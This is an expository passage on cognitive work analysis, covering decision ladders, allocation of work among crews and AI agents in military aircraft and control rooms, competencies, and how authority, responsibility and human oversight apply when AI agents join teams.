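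People rarely work through the whole ladder. A novice may have to, but experienced people take shortcuts. A leap goes from one state of knowledge to another with no processing in between. A shunt joins a data-processing step to a state of knowledge further along. Sources differ on its direction. Jenkins's thesis first defines a shunt as running from a step to a state, but the shunts drawn for this exercise run from a state to a step. No shortcut connects two steps, because that would leave out the knowledge the first step produced.

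The thesis identifies three leaps and four shunts in the exercise. In the shortest leap, a sensor records a target's type and location and sends them to an effecter, who drops all other tasks and goes straight there without anyone calculating a threat or a priority. Another leap starts after the threat and priority are known and skips the choice of effecter, which makes sense if sensors and effecters work in fixed pairs. In one of the shunts, the sensor's record leads directly to choosing an effecter, without any judgement of threat.

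Drawing the shortcuts shows what the effecter misses by taking them. After the shortest leap, the effecter knows where the target is and what it is, but not whether a worse one is nearby. This doesn't matter with a single target, but with ten the effecter could deal with them in a bad order, even if each response was as fast as possible. An analyst can also place the relevant part of the ladder in each cell of the template to show which steps are possible there.

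### Direct reports or central control

Control task analysis describes each activity only by its input and output. In strategies analysis, the analyst sets out the different ways of getting from one to the other. Jenkins and colleagues describe six ways of getting from an identified target to a target that an effecter has attended to.

In the simplest strategy, a sensor sends the position of a single target directly to an effecter. Neither calculates the target's threat or compares it with other targets, so effecters attend to targets in the order sensors find them. In the most centralised strategy, the report goes to a central point, which prioritises the target against all the others, selects a suitable effecter and sends the target to it. The other four strategies fall between these extremes. For example, a sensor can report a target's threat as well as its position directly to an effecter.

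The simplest strategy needs one message and almost no thought. It corresponds to the shortest leap on the ladder and has the same weakness. The centralised strategy can account for the conflict between distance and danger, because one place has information about every target and every effecter. But it takes longer, and the whole system has to wait if reports pile up there.

Jenkins and colleagues expect that teams may do better with some central coordination once they grow past a certain size, and that a large number of targets could have the same effect. They call for experiments to decide how to distribute the workload.

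People might not switch strategies in the right direction by themselves. Naikar points out that people tend to use mentally demanding strategies when they have time and easier ones when they are busy. If Jenkins and colleagues are right about large numbers of targets, people in the exercise would need the most demanding strategy when they are most inclined to drop it.

Strategies analysis is the least developed of the three parts. Vicente proposed a diagram for it, the information flow map, but acknowledged that the map was less mature than the decision ladder. In 2023, *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* still described the choice of tools as an area for further research. Strategies analysis can also be a lot of work, since Jenkins's thesis recommends a separate analysis for every cell of the template in which an activity can take place. In this small exercise, two functions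 have one possible situation each and four have three, which makes fourteen analyses.

### Why the analysis leaves out the actors

Researchers in the field agree that the model of the work domain should be independent of actors and their goals. It would be quicker to decide at the start that a commander prioritises the targets and then describe how commanders do it, and some analysts have worked in roughly this way. When Cummings and Guerlain designed a display for redirecting missiles in flight, they first studied the actors and their social interactions, then used the results to build their work domain analysis. Jenkins and colleagues called this a novel way to find constraints but urged caution, because the resulting model could depend on the actors studied.

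The main reason for that independence is that people avoid some strategies only because they are too laborious for a person. Under time pressure, experienced people usually recognise a familiar type of situation and do what has worked before, and seldom list and compare the options. An analyst who described only what people do would therefore omit the comparison, even though a machine might do it easily. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* recommends keeping such strategies open for this reason, and adds that a machine may do the same work by a method no person would use.

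In the sensor-effecter exercise, for example, suppose six effecters are free and six targets are waiting, with one effecter to go to each. There are 720 ways to pair them. A commander with a radio would not compare them all, let alone start again each time a sensor reported something new. A computer could compare them all in far less than a second, and do so again after each new report. Comparing every pairing uses the same resources and serves the same purpose as the other six strategies, but it would not appear in a study of how commanders work.

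It doesn't appear in the analysis by Jenkins and colleagues either. They set out to capture the strategies that were "common and most likely", which is a sensible way to keep a demonstration short but may miss others that are possible. Leaving out the actors' names does not by itself free an analyst from the actors' habits. Someone still has to think of the unusual strategy, and the framework helps less with that than with recording it afterwards.

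A drawback of leaving the actors out for so long is that the analyst may spend weeks describing possibilities that no available person or machine could take up. In this framework, the analyst removes the impossible ones later, when considering who could do what. Removing an option at that stage is easy, whereas an option the analyst excluded at the outset may never come up again.

### Is the decision ladder a model of one human mind?

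One objection to the claim that these parts are neutral between people and machines is that the decision ladder looks like a model of human thought. It begins with an alert, continues through observation and interpretation, and ends in action. If it is such a model, a designer who uses it has already assumed that a person will do the work, and any machine will have to fit a human pattern.

The decision ladder's history makes it easy to mistake for a model of a human decision-maker. Rasmussen's *The human data processor as a system component* (1974) describes the ladder's sequence as the steps that a novice must take. Another of his early papers, *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, opens with the need to model the performance of human operators. Researchers also compare the ladder with models that are about people. Naikar's *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template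 and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* compares it with a well-known account of how experienced people decide by recognising familiar situations, and finds several similarities as well as differences.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that the ladder only appears to fit Hollnagel and Woods's description of an information-processing model, which runs in sequence and concerns what happens inside the processor. Both Rasmussen and Vicente stated that the ladder is a template for designers, not a model of anyone's mental processes. The ladder's circles represent facts about the work that matter for action. For example, how a target ranks against the others is a fact about the targets, whoever works it out.

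Practice supports the reply to some extent. Elix and Naikar rewrite the steps as questions about the work, such as what is going on and what the options are, and several actors can share in answering them. Ashoori and Burns joined several ladders into a "decision wheel", where activity can start anywhere, repeat, and happen in several places at once. *Using the Decision-Ladder to Add a Formative Element to Naturalistic Decision-Making Research* (2010) uses the ladder to describe how soldiers on land could tell friend from enemy, "independent of situation or actor". In the sensor-effecter exercise, one ladder begins with a sensor and ends with an effecter, so it cannot model the mind of either one.

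These examples counter the objection that the ladder describes a single mind. They are weaker evidence that it suits every kind of machine, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that more work is needed on how the framework should account for intelligent machines. A neural network might take in camera images and output a chosen target, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a threat or a priority. The ladder would describe that network's operation poorly, but a designer could still use it to find out what information the people around the network would lack. A commander who had to take over halfway through, or an effecter who had reason to doubt the choice, would need to know the target's threat and priority, and the designer would have to supply that knowledge from another source.

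## How does it determine who can do what?

The first three parts of the framework produce several diagrams of the work, but none of them shows who does it. In the fourth part, social organisation and cooperation analysis, the analyst works out which actors could take on which pieces of the work. Analysts first did this by colouring in the existing diagrams. Naikar and Elix later proposed identifying the allocations that can never work and leaving all the others open.

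### Colouring the diagrams by actor

Vicente's 1999 book suggests reusing the earlier diagrams for the fourth part of the analysis rather than offering a special one. Analysts choose a colour for each actor or group and shade whatever that actor or group can deal with. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2022 review, still lists colour codes as the technique for this part.

In *Using cognitive work analysis to explore activity allocation within military domains*, Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues (2008) coloured the diagrams for software that British army crews use to plan helicopter missions. Crews plan beforehand because in the air they are busy navigating, keeping time, watching for hazards and talking on the radio. They work at a computer terminal and carry the plan to the aircraft on a data cartridge. According to Jenkins's thesis, which describes the study in full, the researchers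 learned about the work from four flight instructors and serving airmen, who also corrected drafts of the diagrams.

The experts named five groups of actors:

- the aircrew, who fly the mission and are ultimately responsible for the plan
- the squadron's planning-system operator, who helps the aircrew draw up plans and transfers the data
- the operations officer and the commander
- the electronic warfare officer, who advises on enemy equipment and how to counter it
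- the staff of the combined air operations centre, who keep the flights of all three armed services out of each other's way

The contextual activity template for this work has 17 functions, such as planning the route and calculating the payload, and four situations: at the planning terminal, in the aircraft before take-off, at a forward point for refuelling and rearming, and in the air. Before the researchers added any colours, the template looked flexible because 11 of the functions could occur in all four situations. The other six could occur only at the terminal.

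The researchers then shaded two levels of the abstraction hierarchy, the purpose-related functions and the object-related processes. They left the top two levels plain because the system's purpose and values apply to everyone. Finally, they coloured each cell of the template to show which groups could carry out that function in that situation. Several colours in one cell mean that any of those groups could do the work, alone or together. The researchers deliberately did not judge which group would do it best.

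At the terminal, the aircrew could perform all 17 functions, and other groups could perform many of them too. In the air, only the aircrew could reasonably perform the functions, except for calculating timings. The coloured template showed that moving more of the planning into the air would give nearly all of the extra work to the people flying the helicopter. The plain template didn't show this, and might have encouraged a designer to make that change because information about conditions is more up to date in the air.

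The cause was mainly technical, since people on the ground had no way to plan with a crew in flight. Jenkins and his co-authors thought better networks could change this, but the army would have to deal with questions of trust before anyone took responsibility away from a pilot. They saw an easier gain on the ground, where sharing data between terminals over a simple local network could let other groups take over many of the less safety-critical functions while the pilots did the rest. The existing software didn't support this because it largely reproduced the old paper process on a screen. The researchers passed their recommendations to the developers of the next planning tool but did not test whether sharing the work made planning faster.

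An analyst who colours diagrams also has to choose how finely to divide the work. The helicopter study allocates functions such as route planning. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) works one level down the hierarchy, giving autonomous agents roles made up of actions such as moving forward, turning, collecting and stopping. According to the paper, designers could allocate work at either level. An actor allocated route planning, rather than individual turns, is free to decide when to turn.

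### Six limits on allocation

A coloured diagram shows who can do what but not why, so a designer can't tell whether a cell is blank because of a law, a missing radio or a habit. Rasmussen and Vicente listed the considerations that lead people to reorganise their work. Naikar and Elix turn these into six questions about the requirements an allocation must meet.

| Criterion | What the analyst asks | Does it usually give limits that hold in every situation? |
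|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Do policies or regulations restrict who may do this work? | Yes |
| Safety and reliability | Does safety require a particular actor, or more than one? | Yes |
| Access to information or controls | Who can see what the work requires and reach the controls? | Yes |
| Competencies | Could an actor feasibly acquire all the abilities needed? | Yes |
| Coordination | Would this division need more communication than the actors can manage? | Seldom |
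| Workload | Would this division give someone more than they can handle? | Seldom |

Coordination and workload seldom set fixed limits on who can do what, because people sensibly make exceptions. Three dispatchers in an ambulance control room would not normally rank calls together, because they would have to keep agreeing on the order. After a train crash, they might accept the extra talking because no single dispatcher could keep up. If the designer had treated easy coordination as a fixed limit and given only one desk the ranking screen, they could not have shared the work.

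Naikar's earlier list, from 2006, had eight criteria, including enjoyment and availability, which the later list omits. Naikar and Elix found the remaining six sufficient for two military aircraft but accept that other systems may need more. Enjoyment makes little sense as a limit because people can do work they dislike, so it would rarely rule anything out. But without it, an allocation can satisfy all six criteria and still give someone the kind of dull job that Fitts's group warned against in 1951.

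### A maritime surveillance aircraft

Naikar and Elix applied the criteria to a future Royal Australian Air Force aircraft that would search the sea for targets such as submarines. It has two seats on the flight deck, two observer stations with windows, and six workstations in the cabin.

Compliance with air force regulations determines who can be captain. The captain must be one of the flying crew, not one of the tactical crew in the cabin, so work that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons, has to stay on the flight deck.

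One person could fly the aircraft, but the air force requires two for safety and reliability. A designer who compared only abilities would see no reason for the second pilot.

Access to information limits who can look for targets by eye, because only the people on the flight deck and at the observer stations have a window. Access to controls limits who can operate the radar, the cameras, the acoustic sensors and the equipment that picks up other vessels' electronic signals. All four can be operated from any of the six workstations.

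The remaining criteria conflict over how to assign those sensors. Giving all four to one person would eliminate almost all coordination, since nobody would have to pass on what they had detected. But that person would take too long to train and have too much to do, so the air force needs to divide the sensors among several people.

The result is a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which lists the work each actor can take on after the analyst has removed impossible and forbidden options. Naikar and Elix could publish only a simplified version, and the table below simplifies it further.

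| Position | Work that a person there can take on |
|---|---|
| Flight deck (two seats) | Flying, navigating, work that needs the captain's authority, looking for targets through a window, and some of the work of detecting and identifying targets from sensor data |
| Observer stations (two) | Looking for targets through a window and some of the navigation work |
| Workstations (six) | Operating the sensors, detecting and identifying targets, commanding the mission and some of the navigation work |

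Several kinds of work appear in more than one row. An organisation chart would normally give each of them a single owner.

### Counting the possibilities

The diagram can leave many allocations open. If *n* actors are eligible for a function, each either takes part or does not, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Excluding the one in which nobody does the work leaves 2ⁿ − 1 ways to allocate the function.

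If only the two people on the flight deck can look for targets, there are three possibilities: the first person does it, the second does it, or they share it. If the two observers can look too, four people are eligible and there are 15 possibilities. The formula gives an upper limit, which other rules can lower. For example, two people are eligible to fly the aircraft, but the safety rule requires both, so only one of the three possibilities remains.

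Six eligible people can hold one function in 63 ways. If fifteen functions were open to the same six people, and each choice were independent of the others, there would be 63¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possibilities. Naikar and Elix made a rough count for the real aircraft, where the numbers of functions and eligible people vary, and reached a total of the same order.

Now suppose the air force adds an AI agent with a camera feed covering the view from the windows. Naikar and Elix count automated agents as actors, as Rasmussen and Vicente did, so the agent goes into the diagram alongside the crew. Five actors can now look for targets, and the number of possibilities rises from 15 to 31. The 16 new possibilities are the agent alone and the agent with each of the 15 combinations of people.

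A compliance rule can remove some of these. *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system, so designers must build human oversight into the organisation around it. The air force might do this in several ways.

| Hypothetical rule | Possibilities removed | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about the agent | 0 | 31 |
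| At least one person must share the search | 1 (the agent alone) | 30 |
| If the agent takes part, someone on the flight deck must too | 4 (the agent alone, with either observer, or with both observers) | 27 |
| The agent may not take part | 16 | 15 |

The rule in the second row removes only one of the 31 possibilities, but it is the only one that frees all four people for other work, which may be why the air force wanted the agent. So the number of possibilities a rule removes is a poor guide to how much the rule matters.

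The formula also counts every way of sharing the work as one possibility. An observer and the agent might each search half of the sea, or the observer might check every sighting the agent reports, or only glance at the agent's screen once an hour. These arrangements differ greatly in workload and in how likely the pair is to miss a submarine.

### What actors can do and what they will do

The diagram shows what each actor can be responsible for, but Naikar and Elix leave it to the crew to settle who is responsible for what at a given moment. A person at one workstation might command the mission for a whole flight, but on another flight might become overloaded and hand command to a colleague at the next workstation. If an electrical failure disabled all the sensors, the crew might put extra people at the windows.

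A designer can plan for 10²⁷ arrangements without listing them, because each position only has to support all the work that a person there can take on. For example, every workstation needs the information for commanding the mission, even if its usual occupant never does so. Training has to cover the same range of work. When the diagram includes automation, the designer also has to support the communication that each possible division of work between people and machines would require. In Naikar and Elix's account, people still choose among the possibilities because, they say, only people can take ownership of a problem.

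Naikar and Elix disagree with Rasmussen's group and Vicente on this point. They argue that the method in the earlier texts only describes arrangements that analysts have observed, or would consider reasonable, in recurring situations. Their main example is Vicente's analysis of a hospital, in which he shades an abstraction-decomposition space to show how a surgeon and an anaesthesiologist divide the work during an operation. He adds that the division may be different before the operation begins. Displays built from that shading would support the usual division in each phase, but they might not support the team in an emergency that required a division nobody had seen.

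The criticism applies only partly to the helicopter study. Its colours show what each group is capable of doing, including work the group does not usually do, so the study is more than a record of practice. But it covers only four familiar situations and has no column for others, such as an unplanned landing away from any base. Naikar and Elix avoid this problem by asking which limits would hold in any situation. They prefer to start from all three of the earlier parts, but accept work domain analysis alone when time is short, because it covers unforeseen events as well as familiar ones.

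But a limit that holds in every situation may not hold for every design. Only four people can look for targets by eye because of where the manufacturer put the windows, and the hypothetical camera feed would remove that limit. The air force could also rewrite the regulation about the captain. An analyst therefore has to record the reason for each limit and redraw the diagram when the reason no longer applies.

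### From the diagram to a design

A designer with 10²⁷ possible arrangements still has to decide what to build. Supporting all of them gives people more to learn and can fill their displays with information they rarely use. Naikar and Elix suggest ways to reduce this burden, such as letting a crew member learn a senior role gradually as deputy to the person who holds it. They acknowledge that they have demonstrated their approach only as a concept and that others still need to establish whether it is feasible in industry.

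In a later case, Elix and Naikar's *Designing for Adaptation in Workers' Individual Behaviours and Collective Structures* considered who should operate a drone from a P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft. Their diagram showed that any of the six people at the workstations could pilot the drone and use its sensor. The two people on the flight deck could use the sensor, and the two observers could do so only if designers gave them tactical displays. The most obvious design equipped the whole crew to operate the drone, and the most obvious alternative equipped one or two people.

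To get beyond these, Elix and Naikar compared four crew roles using the same six criteria. The comparison included these points:

| Role | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senior tactical commander | Can direct an aircraft tactically and is already involved in releasing the drone | Could lose the overall picture by concentrating on the drone |
| Junior tactical commander | Can navigate and has less need of the overall picture | Has less experience of directing an aircraft tactically |
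| Acoustic sensor operators | Know the target's behaviour well and can share work between them | Could lose track of a submarine while attending to the drone |
| Operators of the other sensors | Have the lowest workload and know how to avoid collisions | Are the least experienced members of the crew |

None of the four was competent to fly an aircraft, and compliance did not separate them. Many of the differences came from coordination and workload, which seldom set fixed limits. So the firm criteria remove allocations from the diagram, and then all the criteria help the designer weigh those that remain. This weighing resembles the older comparison of strengths, except that the designer compares roles within a crew and considers what else each person would have to neglect.

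The Australian air force accepted the resulting design for further development, and the analysts finished within the project's schedule, budget and staffing. This is reasonable evidence that the method can produce a design a customer wants. It doesn't show that crews using the design would perform better than crews in which everyone, or only one person, could operate the drone.

### What abilities the actors need

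The fifth part, competencies analysis, overlaps with the fourth because competencies are among the six criteria. An analyst might start with a rough judgement that one person could learn to operate two sensors, work out in detail what that involves, and then go back and change the diagram if that is too much for one person.

The usual tool is Rasmussen's 1983 scheme of skills, rules and knowledge, which distinguishes three ways a person can control their actions.

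Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs no conscious attention, such as keeping a helicopter level. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar cue and applies a stored if-then rule, learned from experience or a procedure. People can usually describe the rule they are following. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person reasons from the goal and an understanding of how the system works. This is slow and takes effort, but it is the only one of the three that works when no rule fits.

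A task can move between these levels as a beginner gains experience, and an expert who has relied on rules for months may suddenly have to reason again. Jenkins's thesis reports that Vicente advised designers to let people use skills and rules as far as possible, and to make it easy to switch to reasoning when they have a problem to solve.

In 2006, Kilgore and St-Cyr turned the scheme into a table they called an inventory. Each row is a data-processing step from a decision ladder, and the columns show how a person could perform that step at each level. Their example comes from simulated air traffic control, where a controller has to reroute aircraft that may come too close together. Two of the steps are as follows.

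| Step | Using skill | Using rules | Using knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether two aircraft on converging paths will meet | See directly from the display how soon each will reach the crossing point | If the distances are equal and the speeds are equal, they will arrive together | Calculate each arrival time from speed, heading and position |
| Choose how to reroute them | Move the flight path on the display | Recognise a standard type of conflict and apply the usual solution | Work out a new path, weighing urgency, priority, efficiency and passengers' convenience |

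The columns are not interchangeable, as an invented example shows. Two aircraft are each 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and flying at 400 knots. Both will arrive in six minutes, and the rule detects the conflict. If the second aircraft is instead 45 nautical miles away and flying at 450 knots, it will still arrive in six minutes, but the rule misses the conflict because the distances and speeds differ. A controller who calculates the times will find the conflict, and so will one whose display shows time to the crossing point.

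An analyst can use the inventory to check a design. Kilgore and St-Cyr argue that an empty cell in the knowledge column may mean the display does not give people enough information to solve an unfamiliar problem. If the controller's screen showed distances but not speeds, for instance, nobody could calculate the arrival times. The filled cells show which abilities the work requires, and an organisation can use them to select and train people.

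Together with the diagram of work organisation possibilities, these profiles show what extra abilities people need to work flexibly. Someone who might operate any of four sensors needs the abilities for all four, including enough understanding to cope when one works in an unexpected way. In the hypothetical aircraft with an AI agent, an observer who might take over the search needs the skill to spot small objects on the water, the rules for telling a periscope from a wave, and enough knowledge of the camera to judge what it could have missed.

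The scheme is less useful for describing the agent. Unlike the decision ladder, it is an account of human performance, and the differences between its levels depend on human attention. A program could calculate arrival times for every pair of aircraft several times a second, so it would not need the rule about equal distances and speeds. The analyst can still use the rows of the inventory to specify what the program must determine, but needs evidence about that particular program to judge how reliably it does so. That evidence may not exist yet if the developers are still deciding what the program will be able to do.

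## Is an AI agent a tool or a member of the team?

An analyst who adds an AI agent to the model of an ambulance control room can treat it as a physical object, like the dispatchers' radios, treat it as an actor, like the dispatchers, or give it its own abstraction hierarchy. Physical objects belong at the bottom of the abstraction hierarchy, while the analyst considers actors in the fourth part of the analysis. The choice affects which problems the analysis reveals.

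### The agent as a piece of equipment

Rasmussen's 1986 book treated automation as a component of the work domain, near the bottom of the hierarchy, with a washing machine as one example. Under this approach, the agent appears beside the radios and maps, with links up to the function of ranking emergencies. The links show what the service would lose if the agent stopped working. That may be enough for a pump, but an agent that ranks calls needs a basis for its ranking, and the diagram doesn't show it.

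Suppose the developers trained the agent to predict which callers a hospital would admit. A choking child might die within minutes, or go home the same evening if a crew clears the airway in time. The agent could therefore rank the child below a patient who needs a week in hospital but can safely wait an hour for an ambulance. The agent would be working as its developers intended, and an analyst looking at the links would have no reason to suspect a problem.

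Something can be at the bottom of the hierarchy without being a tool. In the sensor-effecter exercise, Jenkins and his colleagues put people there too, as resources with certain abilities. The difficulty arises when the agent appears only at that level.

### A second hierarchy for the automation

Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, represented automation in its own hierarchy. In their camera example, one hierarchy covers the camera and the other covers the automatic systems that move its parts and control the exposure. Links between the two show which parts of the automation act on which parts of the camera.

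They compared this with a decision ladder for the same camera. The ladder shows how the automatic actions alternate with the photographer's. The hierarchies show which components the automation uses for control and which purposes those components serve. Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that the photographer also needs the information in the hierarchies, which an analyst who draws only the ladder would normally miss.

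For example, a camera's automatic system may keep the shutter open longer in dim light to get the brightness right, which blurs a running dog. The automation achieves its own purpose but defeats the photographer's. With one hierarchy for the photographer's work and a second for the automation, the analyst can see both purposes and the shutter that connects them. In the control room, the second hierarchy would have "predict hospital admission" at the top, and anyone comparing it with the ambulance service's purpose could ask about the choking child.

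The method suits automation that people have to diagnose or repair. It is less convenient while designers are still deciding how much to automate, because the second hierarchy describes one particular machine. That hierarchy may also be hard to complete for an agent built on a neural network. A camera's engineers can list the components that control exposure, but an agent's developers may know its purpose and hardware without being able to fill in the levels between them.

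A doctoral thesis from Delft, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, also separates the automation from the work domain, but for a different reason. The separation lets the person and the automation work from the same representation of the domain's constraints. For instance, a dispatcher and an agent might share one map of closed roads and available crews. If they disagree about an ambulance, the dispatcher can at least rule out different facts as the cause.

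### One hierarchy in two shades

The analyst can also draw a single hierarchy that leaves out the automation, then shade the functions that the automation performs. The same hierarchy can be shaded again for a different design and the two compared. This resembles colouring diagrams by actor, except that the shading starts at the top level, which Jenkins and his colleagues left uncoloured in the helicopter study.

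Share trading shows what the top levels can add. In basket trading, a trader decides what proportion of each share to hold, software draws up the orders, and the trader checks them before they go to the market. In trend following, an algorithm watches prices and buys and sells by itself. Both have the same purposes, but their shading differs.

| Level | Basket trading | Trend following |
|---|---|---|
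| Functional purpose | The trader is in charge of making a profit and keeping within the law | The algorithm pursues the profit, and the trader keeps the trading within the law |
| Values and priority measures | The trader handles all of them | The algorithm balances gains against losses, and the trader looks after ethics, laws and policies |
| The three lower levels | The trader and the software share the work | The trader and the algorithm share the work, but the algorithm chooses when to buy and sell |

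In trend following, the algorithm works toward one purpose while the trader protects another, and the same trade can affect both. A diagram that showed the algorithm only as equipment would leave out this division.

Shading does not explain how the algorithm works, so a trader who had to find a fault in it would still want the second hierarchy. The shading is also ambiguous when a person and a machine share a function, because a box with both shades could mean that they take turns or that one checks the other.

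### The agent as an actor

In the fourth part of the analysis, the analyst can include the agent alongside the people in the diagram of work organisation possibilities, as Naikar and Elix recommend. The analyst can then see whom the agent might share work with and what information they would need to exchange.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* proposes renaming the fifth part of cognitive work analysis "actor competencies analysis" because Vicente's term, "worker competencies", suggests a person. Analysts who consider only people at this stage are likely to ask what people must be able to do to cope with the machine. If they include the agent, they can also ask what it would need to be able to do to work with people, such as warn a dispatcher that a caller's speech was too unclear to rank.

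This drawing shows what the agent might do in the control room but not how, which is the opposite of the second hierarchy's weakness. The drawings are compatible, and an analyst with enough time could use all of them for an important agent.

### An agent that schedules road repairs

In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson examine where an AI system belongs in the hierarchy, using the case of a team of people and an AI agent that schedules road maintenance. They found that the agent operates at the levels of object-related processes and purpose-related functions, and from there influences the system's values. A tool supporting human activity would operate below both, at the level of physical objects.

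For example, postponing the resurfacing of a busy junction until the school holidays reduces traffic delays but leaves drivers on a worn surface for longer. Whoever draws up the schedule is deciding how to balance delays against safety, even if nobody asked them to.

Ordinary equipment also has links to higher levels. A radio makes it possible to transmit data, and a dispatcher uses it to communicate a position. The scheduling agent differs because it performs a purpose-related function itself, and so settles questions that the people using a radio would settle for themselves.

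Baber and his co-authors conclude that introducing the AI means redesigning the system around it, because overseeing it creates new tasks for people. They describe two ways to handle these tasks. Road traffic managers could extend their present role to include maintenance scheduling, or the highway engineers might need an additional role for someone who works with the AI system and confirms its schedule. Either change could require more coordination with the other roles, which may offset part of the work that the agent saves.

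They also hold that oversight must give people meaningful control of the AI system. An engineer who receives 200 scheduled jobs at 8.30 and must confirm them by 9.00 has nine seconds for each, and will probably confirm them all. The case shows how to find the new tasks before anyone builds the system. We cannot tell from a model of the work whether a confirming engineer would notice a bad schedule.

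### Who answers for what the agent does?

Authority is permission to decide or act without first asking someone else. Responsibility is a duty to make sure something is done properly and to answer for it if it is not. Someone can have one without the other, and an allocation that specifies only who performs each function does not specify who has authority or responsibility for it.

*Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* separates responsibility in prospect, such as for completing a future task, from responsibility in retrospect, for a failure that has already happened. Designers need the first kind. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical systems that use AI, notes that philosophers and lawyers have usually looked backwards, whereas safety engineers must also predict harm in order to prevent it. It applies four senses of the word, which it takes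 from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- role responsibility, the duties that come with a position
- causal responsibility, having brought something about
- legal responsibility, being liable for it under the law
- moral responsibility, deserving blame or credit for it

An AI agent can be causally responsible for an outcome, since its schedule may be the reason a road stayed unrepaired. The dispute is about whether it can be responsible in the other senses.

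The trend-following algorithm buys a share when its average price over the last 50 days rises above its average over the last 200, provided that a second indicator suggests the share has been oversold. It then places ten orders, each for a random number of shares between 400 and 800. It has the authority to buy up to 8,000 shares on one signal without anyone's approval. The trader may cancel orders or stop the whole system but cannot change the buying rule while the system is running.

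If few people are selling that day and every share costs 50 cents more than the algorithm's target price, one signal could cost the client an extra $4,000. The orders go out in milliseconds, so the trader learns of them afterwards, but the client still calls the trader. The trader's formal authority to intervene is of little use for this purchase because there was no time to exercise it.

The firm could correct the mismatch in several ways. It could reduce the algorithm's authority by making it wait for approval after the first order. That would limit the extra cost to $400, but it would also sacrifice the speed the firm bought the algorithm for. It could move some of the responsibility to the developer who wrote the buying rule. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* allows for this by counting a machine's original designers, and the people who program it before an operation,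 among the possible actors. Or the firm could let the trader set a price each morning above which the algorithm may not buy. The trader would then use their authority in advance, when there is time to think. The last option seems best for this failure, though it works only for dangers somebody has thought of.

Dettling and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch in safety-critical control work. As decision logic moves into the automation, people shift from controlling to monitoring. They remain responsible for decisions they may no longer be able to understand or influence. People in this position may also be blamed unfairly. *What's my role?* discusses the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while a human operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. A company that employs such an operator can shift some of the risk of its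 design onto that person, perhaps without meaning to.

Analysts can look for these problems before anything goes wrong. Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, recommends a simple picture of who is responsible for what among a system's people and automated parts. It can reveal responsibilities that nobody holds or that the wrong actor holds, and actors who hold too many. Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, start from a cognitive work analysis and add points of responsibility and "decision points", where an agent has a choice of actions. In the trading case, the algorithm's main decision point comes when it acts on a signal, while the trader's comes in the morning, before the algorithm starts. If the analyst marks the trader as responsible for the purchase price, it becomes obvious that the trader is responsible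 for the result of a decision the algorithm makes later.

### Could the agent hold some of the responsibility?

Baber and his co-authors rule this out. Mälardalen University's *Who is responsible when AI goes wrong* reports the opposing view of Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, who argues that responsibility has to be shared and that designers must build AI systems to handle part of it in a structured, transparent way. Her main reason is that AI systems already act too fast and on too large a scale for any person to oversee. If she is right about this, requiring a person to always oversee the system may make that person responsible in name only, like the engineer with nine seconds for each job.

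This disagreement arises partly because people use "responsibility" in different senses. A designer can give an agent some of the duties of a responsible role, such as keeping a record of its reasons, refusing orders above a limit and alerting a person when it is unsure. These are functions, and the analyst can allocate them like any others. But an agent cannot compensate the trader's client or lose a licence. If it performs its duties badly, some person or organisation still has to answer for having assigned them.

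Dodig-Crnkovic's point about speed is a strong objection to oversight in which a person checks each action as it happens. It is a weaker objection to oversight in which people set limits beforehand and review results afterwards. Where neither kind of oversight would prevent serious harm, a designer who accepts the position of Baber and his co-authors would have to withhold the authority from the agent.

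### The argument about "teammate"

People have long disputed the word "teammate", partly because it seems to imply that a machine gets a share of this authority. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews the main positions.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call AI systems "supertools". He argues that the language of teams hides people's special responsibility and encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do differently. Advait Sarkar, who shares this preference, points out that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, rather than using a single scale from manual to automatic, and usually aims for a high level of both. For example, a digital camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to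 photograph and when.

Critics answer that an AI agent can be a teammate to humans without being like a human. They also find Shneiderman's examples, which include cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots, too simple to represent demanding work in which several things happen at once. The camera in particular has only one user and does not involve a team.

Those who favour "teammate" disagree about what a machine must do to count as one. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots did not qualify, because team members must share goals and mental models, trust each other and put the group's needs before their own. Others ask only that the machine can make decisions in its field, respond to new problems and coordinate with people. Another group takes working animals as its model. A search dog, for example, can find people its handler could not, but it isn't expected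 to understand the rescue plan.

*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) argues that capability alone does not make a machine a teammate. Among other things, the pilot and the machine must be able to predict each other, share common ground and adapt together, and the machine must be open to direction. On this view, a highly capable agent that nobody could predict or redirect would be a poor teammate.

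Xu and Gao accept the word "teammate" for an AI system, which they treat as a cognitive agent, but they make people the leaders of the team, with ultimate authority. They see no contradiction in this, since members of a human team do not all have the same authority either. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, acknowledges Shneiderman's concern that the idea of teaming could lead to a loss of human control, and gives it as the reason why people must keep the final decision. Xu and Gao also model the AI agent's processing on a human's, which fits poorly with the framework's origins, because Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system by what it does and left its internal workings open. Shneiderman's warning about imitation seems fair here.

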